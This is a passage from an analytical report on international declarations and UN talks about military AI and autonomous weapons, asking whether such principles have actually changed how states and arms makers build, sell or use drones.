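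At the third summit, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the final declaration, and the United States and China both declined (Pandey 2026, *US, China Skip Joint AI Warfare Pledge As Global Divide Deepens*). The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, according to Capacity. Lagona, in *A Race Without Rules*, calls the result a retreat from Seoul by both the United States and China, though China had not signed in 2024 either. The drop from about 60 signatories to 35 suggests that even voluntary promises have become harder to obtain.

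The UN has since begun its own, broader discussion of military AI. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, describes a three-day meeting in Geneva that June as the first such UN meeting. SIPRI (2025) had warned that states might be missing an opportunity to connect the talks on autonomous weapons with this wider debate. Connecting them could help states address software that suggests targets to a human operator, which a treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover.

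### Have the rules changed what armies do?

There seems to be no clear public case in which the principles and declarations led anyone to cancel a weapon, remove an operating mode, refuse a sale or keep an approval step. One might expect to find such cases if these documents had changed conduct.

Apparent examples of states accepting limits on autonomous weapons had other causes. The United States ended its early radar-hunting drones because of their cost and complexity. IAI developed a datalink for the Harpy about a decade before the CCW talks began, so the talks did not prompt it. Neither the American pressure on Israel over China's Harpys nor Canada's ban on camera exports for the TB2 was about human control. Ukrainian officers kept people in charge of attacks largely because they did not trust the software.

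Anthropic's refusal is the closest example of a sale restricted because of autonomy. But a private company set that limit under its own policy, and the government it was dealing with rejected it.

STM may be responding to some pressure. It stressed operator control when it announced its first European sale of the Kargu, but was advertising full autonomy again four months later. The customer, which is in NATO and the EU, may well have wanted operator control for legal or political reasons. It would take the contract or the customer's legal review to show whether international principles played a part, and whether STM removed the autonomous mode or only left it out of the announcement.

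The lack of known cases is only limited evidence that the directive has had no effect. Armies rarely announce that lawyers have stopped a weapon, and the directive could work without any formal refusal. An engineer who wants to avoid a long review by senior officials may include a human approval step from the start, and no record would show that the directive had influenced the design. Comparing the requirements for similar American weapons from before and after 2012 could reveal such an effect, if the Pentagon released them.

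Russia was among the parties that endorsed the principles in 2019, but it still used the Molniya drone that picked out its own target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia.
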